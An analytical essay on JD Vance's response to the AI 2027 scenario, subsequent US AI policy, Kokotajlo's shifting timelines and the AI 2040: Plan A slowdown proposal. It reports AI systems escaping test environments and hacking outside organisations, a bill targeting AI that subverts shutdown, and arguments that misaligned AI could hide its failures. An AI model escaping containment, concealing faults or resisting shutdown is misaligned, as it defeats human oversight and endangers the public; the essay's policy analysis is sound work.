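Both sides of the LessWrong dispute gave Vance too much credit for raising subjects himself. Gyges treated the arms race as the lesson Vance had taken from AI 2027, and the reply treated Vance's openness to a pause as a sign that he understood loss of control. But Douthat had just brought up the arms race, the pause and AI getting out of control.

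The reply is right that AI 2027 isn't needed to explain Vance's concern about China. Two months before the scenario came out, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Emergency blog post* that people had roughly expected some themes of Vance's Paris speech, including American leadership and the danger of authoritarian governments.

Vance's remark about China is only weak evidence that he read AI 2027 as a warning about China, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose he would have raised China in nine out of ten such conversations if he had never opened AI 2027, and in all of them if he had read it as a warning about China. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, hearing him raise China increases the probability of the second from 50% to only about 53%.

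Vance's failure to dismiss a pause is somewhat better evidence that the scenario made him more worried about losing control, because it was a change from Paris. Suppose he had a 50% chance of not dismissing a pause if the scenario hadn't affected him, and a 90% chance if it had made him more worried. Starting from even odds, the probability that it made him more worried rises to about 64%. That shift is small, and the setting could explain his change, since he gave a prepared speech in Paris but was answering a friendly host in Rome.

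The wording of Vance's answer suggests that he had not absorbed the scenario's main argument, because he assumed that China would control its own AI. Gyges is therefore right that reading AI 2027 had not stopped Vance from thinking in terms of a race, but nothing Vance said shows that it taught him to think that way. Vance is also a poor example for the claim that the pause always loses, because he didn't choose when Douthat asked him to.

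Later retellings have gone further than either side. *AI Futures Project* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article from March 2026, says that Vance read AI 2027 and cited its warnings in conversations about international coordination on AI. The Douthat interview supports the claim that he read it, but not that he cited its warnings in those conversations.

The simplest way to tell which reading is right would have been to let Vance finish his sentence. Otherwise, the best evidence would be what he says unprompted. If he began to raise loss of control, or to ask whether Chinese companies could control their systems, that would support the commenter who saw a gain. Citing AI 2027 as a reason to go faster would support Gyges. It would also help if his staff said when he read AI 2027 and what he asked them afterwards.

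Gyges's broader claim is about readers in general, so one politician's case can't settle it, but an experiment could. Researchers could give some congressional staff the full scenario, others a version without the Chinese company, and others nothing, then ask all of them about a pause by America alone and an agreed pause with inspections. If Gyges is right, staff who read the full version should be more hostile to pausing than those who read nothing. If the reply is right, all the staff should be fairly hostile to begin with, and reading the scenario should make them less so.

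## What Vance, the White House and Kokotajlo did afterwards

### Vance's later remarks on AI

On 23 July 2025 Vance took part in the Washington launch of the administration's AI Action Plan, at an event titled "Winning the AI Race". The All-In podcast and Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors, hosted the event. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, one of the podcast's presenters, was also the White House's AI adviser. The running order of Vance's interview there, published as All-In Podcast's *Winning the AI Race*, lists about three minutes on AI policy, three on China, four on diplomacy once AI is in wide use, and more than five on jobs.

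Vance was no more worried about jobs than he had been in Rome. On 4 August, NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone's Job* (2025) reported that he doubted the pessimistic predictions. The journalist Leighton Woodhouse had likened the White House's optimism about AI to earlier optimism about liberal trade. Yglesias had made a similar objection in May. Vance also gave an interview to Glenn Beck, whose audience had already heard from Kokotajlo. According to The Blaze's *Full pedal to the metal*, he told Beck that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that the race to stay ahead would be critical.

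In May 2026 Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Vance told NBC News that what he had read of it sounded "very profound", and he praised the pope for rethinking Catholic social teaching for a changed world. He said AI raised deep questions about how people interact, what skills workers need and how countries fight wars. Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet, JD Vance Ponders* quotes him as adding, "I think we really need moral leadership to think through those questions." He thought the Church was best placed to provide it. He had told Douthat much the same a year earlier. Vance never gave an opinion of AI 2027, though he gave one of the encyclical.

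The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (21 June 2026) found it unclear how Vance's thinking on AI might translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine he was not surprised that the administration had no plan for AI's effects on workers, since no other country seemed to have one either. In Rome, Vance had left a sentence about "the paper" unfinished. Douthat interviewed him again in June 2026, but the published transcript has no discussion of AI.

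Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), published on 2 September, reports that Vance told the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford, who had asked him about the end times, that he sensed "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some of the AI companies. He gave the example of a burial ceremony for a retired AI model. He also called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Axios contrasted the remarks with the administration's promotion of deregulation and data centres, and recalled that Vance had told Air Force Academy graduates earlier in the year that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not ...".

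Most of this continues what Vance said in Rome. The Air Force line comes closest to the subject of AI 2027, but it is about commanders handing decisions to a machine, not about a machine that deceives them. The coverage of these interviews gives no sign that Vance discussed AI 2027, a pause or loss of control again.

### What the administration did

The AI Action Plan is 28 pages long, and the title of its launch event reflects its spirit fairly well. The plan appeared two months after Vance said he had read AI 2027, but it continued the agenda of his Paris speech, which he gave before AI 2027 was published.

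The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of forecasts like Kokotajlo's, argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House took its cues from podcasts such as All-In and Hard Fork, and that their hosts had done little to challenge AI 2027. He thought many of the scenario's talking points had turned up in Washington's, and that national policy now rested on the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would arrive very soon.

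Marcus cites no document or decision that shows this. His account also fits badly with what Sacks, who was part of both the podcast and the White House, said in public. Seventeen days after the Action Plan's launch, Sacks dismissed the kind of sudden take-off that AI 2027 describes. An administration can want to win an AI race without expecting superintelligence in 2027.

The administration's attitude to safety changed unevenly in 2026. According to a 22 May headline on Fortune's *JD Vance* page, technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI, while much of his own movement favoured regulation. Within weeks he signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity. A few days later, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, two members of Congress released a 269-page draft bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to write risk-management plans before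 each release and to report serious safety incidents. For three years, it would also override state laws on developing AI models.

That summer, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and hacked into outside organisations, which their developers had not intended. The incidents put loss of control, which Douthat had raised with Vance as a hypothetical, in the news.

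Trump's position on AI risk remained unclear. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, reported that on 14 September he had dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity. On 29 September he and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) discusses the accord in *What's In A Name?* The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

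In early November, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

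Trump's condition about China resembles the worry Vance voiced in Rome, but that worry is very common in Washington, so the resemblance is weak evidence that either man influenced the other. It is unclear whether Vance was involved in the accord or whether anyone who drafted it had AI 2027 in mind. In the sixteen months between Vance's mention of the paper and the accord, there had been an executive order, a draft bill and a series of escapes by real AI systems. Kokotajlo would welcome outside auditing, but many other people had asked for it too. The accord does not include a pause or an agreement with China.

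### Officials who cited AI 2027 or rejected it

The clearest citation of AI 2027 by a legislator came in the British House of Lords on 22 January 2026, when the Labour peer Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town referred to "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027". Parallel Parliament (2026) has the speech under his name, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the whole exchange. Pitkeathley asked how the government was preparing the country and working with international partners, and whether the Lords could coordinate better in a year without a specialist AI committee. The minister did not mention AI 2027 in reply, but said the AI Security Institute was studying the risks and working with an international network on testing. When another peer asked for a timetable for promised legislation on superintelligence, the minister gave no date and defended regulating AI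 through existing bodies.

Ideas like those in AI 2027 were circulating in the US Congress within weeks of the Vance interview. In June 2025 a House committee held a hearing titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and much of it was about beating China. But thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, also found members asking about AI that might escape human control. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, which is the mechanism behind the intelligence explosion. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, wanted an international framework like the Geneva Conventions. One witness, Mark Beall, distinguished an ordinary contest for economic and military advantage from a race to superintelligence that everyone would probably lose. He proposed that the US hold narrow talks with China about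 certain risks and about verification, while competing with it on everything else.

Moran could have got his point from AI 2027, but AI companies were making similar predictions themselves, including at the same hearing. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, a witness, told the committee that very powerful AI might be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders promoted a far stricter measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid AI that can surpass human cognition, overthrow governments or subvert commands to shut down. Common Dreams described it as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These real incidents had given legislators a reason to act that did not depend on anyone's scenario. Kokotajlo had doubted in his first interview with Douthat that small failures would prompt a government to do anything,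 and he seems to have been too pessimistic about this.

Two White House advisers were hostile to forecasts like Kokotajlo's. One of them, David Sacks, wrote in a post, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates the post to Saturday 9 August 2025, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the text. Sacks said these narratives had predicted that one leading model would improve itself, quickly reach godlike superintelligence and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, kept overtaking one another and were specialising in different things. He did not name AI 2027 in that passage, though its plot is an obvious example of what he meant. He allowed that the situation could change.

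In AI 2027, AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically only in 2027. His evidence, that companies were competing closely in August 2025, therefore could not have refuted the scenario, though it is some evidence against the idea that one company will pull far ahead.

When Kokotajlo's group pushed its dates back, Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods", in Marcus's paraphrase. If that is accurate, Krishnan had paid attention to AI 2027, and it made him trust such forecasts less.

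### Kokotajlo's forecast

The revision that annoyed Krishnan was large. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," Kokotajlo wrote on X, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now forecast superintelligence in 2034. Marcus took this to mean that Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI in the 2020s.

By the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo's dates had moved most of the way back to those in AI 2027. In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded on 27 and 28 July, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give his median for the full automation of AI research and development as the end of 2028, about sixteen months after the matching step in AI 2027. On 3 August he told Lawfare that a scenario with superintelligence in 2030 was "a bit of a long timeline", although his co-author Thomas Larsen's median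 was 2030.

Anyone in government who had planned around a single year would have had to change the plan twice. But superintelligence was always forecast to arrive within a decade, and the case for preparing depends much more on that than on the exact year.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo did not reply to Vance directly after the Rome interview, but in July 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, published a long answer to the question Vance had raised. The group's announcement describes the scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

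The story has AI dominating the presidential election of 2028, when the candidates argue over five plans. Kokotajlo went through them with Lawfare, from fastest to slowest:

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D, the default | Races at full speed | No |
| C | Slows by a few months but keeps its lead | No |
| B | Slows down, and holds China back with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | No |
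| A | Develops AI slowly, in the open and under inspection | Yes |
| S | Shuts development down | Yes |

The table doesn't include the one-sided pause Vance had considered in Rome, though Kokotajlo mentioned it as a further possibility. Plan C is the closest option, and it shows why Kokotajlo wants a deal. He put the American lead at about six months, so if the United States insists on staying ahead, it can spend only part of that time on safety. He told Rodriguez and Cox that this was probably not enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe, because a clever misaligned AI could hide its failures until it was too late, and researchers might have to stop and redo their work several times. He wasn't sure that even ten years would be enough.

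Plan A starts with the supply of chips. The countries that make AI chips and the machines for producing them join the agreement, and all new chips go to registered data centres. Some of these centres only serve customers, and limits on the connections between their chips make it extremely inefficient to train a new model there. Conversations with customers stay private. The other centres do research and training and publish everything they do. Inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland work on site to check that the published record is complete. Each government still regulates its own companies, but anyone can see how each model was trained.

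The group thinks this is affordable. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and the first round of monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars. It would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

The plan includes an unusual safeguard in case the agreement fails. The world would keep building data centres during a long slowdown, so if the two countries fell out over Taiwan, for example, they would start racing again with far more computing power than before. Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. At the tenfold speed, if getting from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year, it would take about five weeks. The group therefore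 wants every data centre built under the deal to be easy to destroy, so that both sides would be back roughly where they began if the deal collapsed. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or they could build them in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

Under Plan A, AI improves more slowly until the mid-2030s, when the countries pause at systems that outperform top human experts. They can stay there indefinitely if nobody knows how to go further safely. By 2036 only 8% of Americans have paid work, so the bank tellers Vance mentioned would also be unlikely to keep their jobs under this plan. Most people live on a dividend from a much larger economy.

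### Would the deal hold?

Friedman makes the main objection to all this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can reveal that a country has broken an agreement, but it gives the country no reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Each side still has to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, and hope that the inspections are not a cover for spying. Friedman adds that the group concedes in its own assessment that many of the essential systems do not exist yet.

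The kill switches partly meet this objection, because a country that leaves the deal also loses the data centres it built under it. They do not help if a government decides that the danger was exaggerated and that it would win a race resumed from where the countries stood before the deal. Kokotajlo's favourite precedent is the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly although the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project. But that alliance lasted while both countries feared a common enemy more than each other, and Plan A needs both governments to fear their own AI in the same way. Kokotajlo has that fear. He told Rodriguez and Cox that under current conditions AI systems were more likely than not to turn on people, but Vance's answer in Rome gave no hint that he agreed.

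Secret projects are a harder problem than the group allows. It argues that a hidden project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a project with 1% of the computing power would work at a tenth of the speed. But the open projects would be going slowly on purpose and publishing their methods, so a secret project could start from the best public research and ignore the speed limit. Whether 1% is small enough depends on how strict the limit is and how soon someone discovers the project.

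Other critics, among them readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that the plan would ever take effect. They called it a wish-list and asked which president could possibly negotiate it. Some worried more about enforcement. One imagined today's immigration agents with a bigger budget and orders to hunt for illegal data centres, and did not trust them to raid only the guilty.

Kokotajlo has moved towards the sceptics on one point. He told Lawfare that he now expects domestic rules to come before a deal with China, and that he might regret that nothing important happens in the AI 2027 story until there is such a deal. He also has a new reply to people who share Vance's worry about America pausing alone. He argued that Chinese companies build largely on American advances, so slowing American research would slow China as well. If so, a pause by America alone would be less dangerous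 than Vance feared, though the effect would fade as China learned to do without American work.

Events after publication encouraged Kokotajlo. A thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably. Still, the authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, those figures imply a chance of about 4% to 17% that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. He told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".
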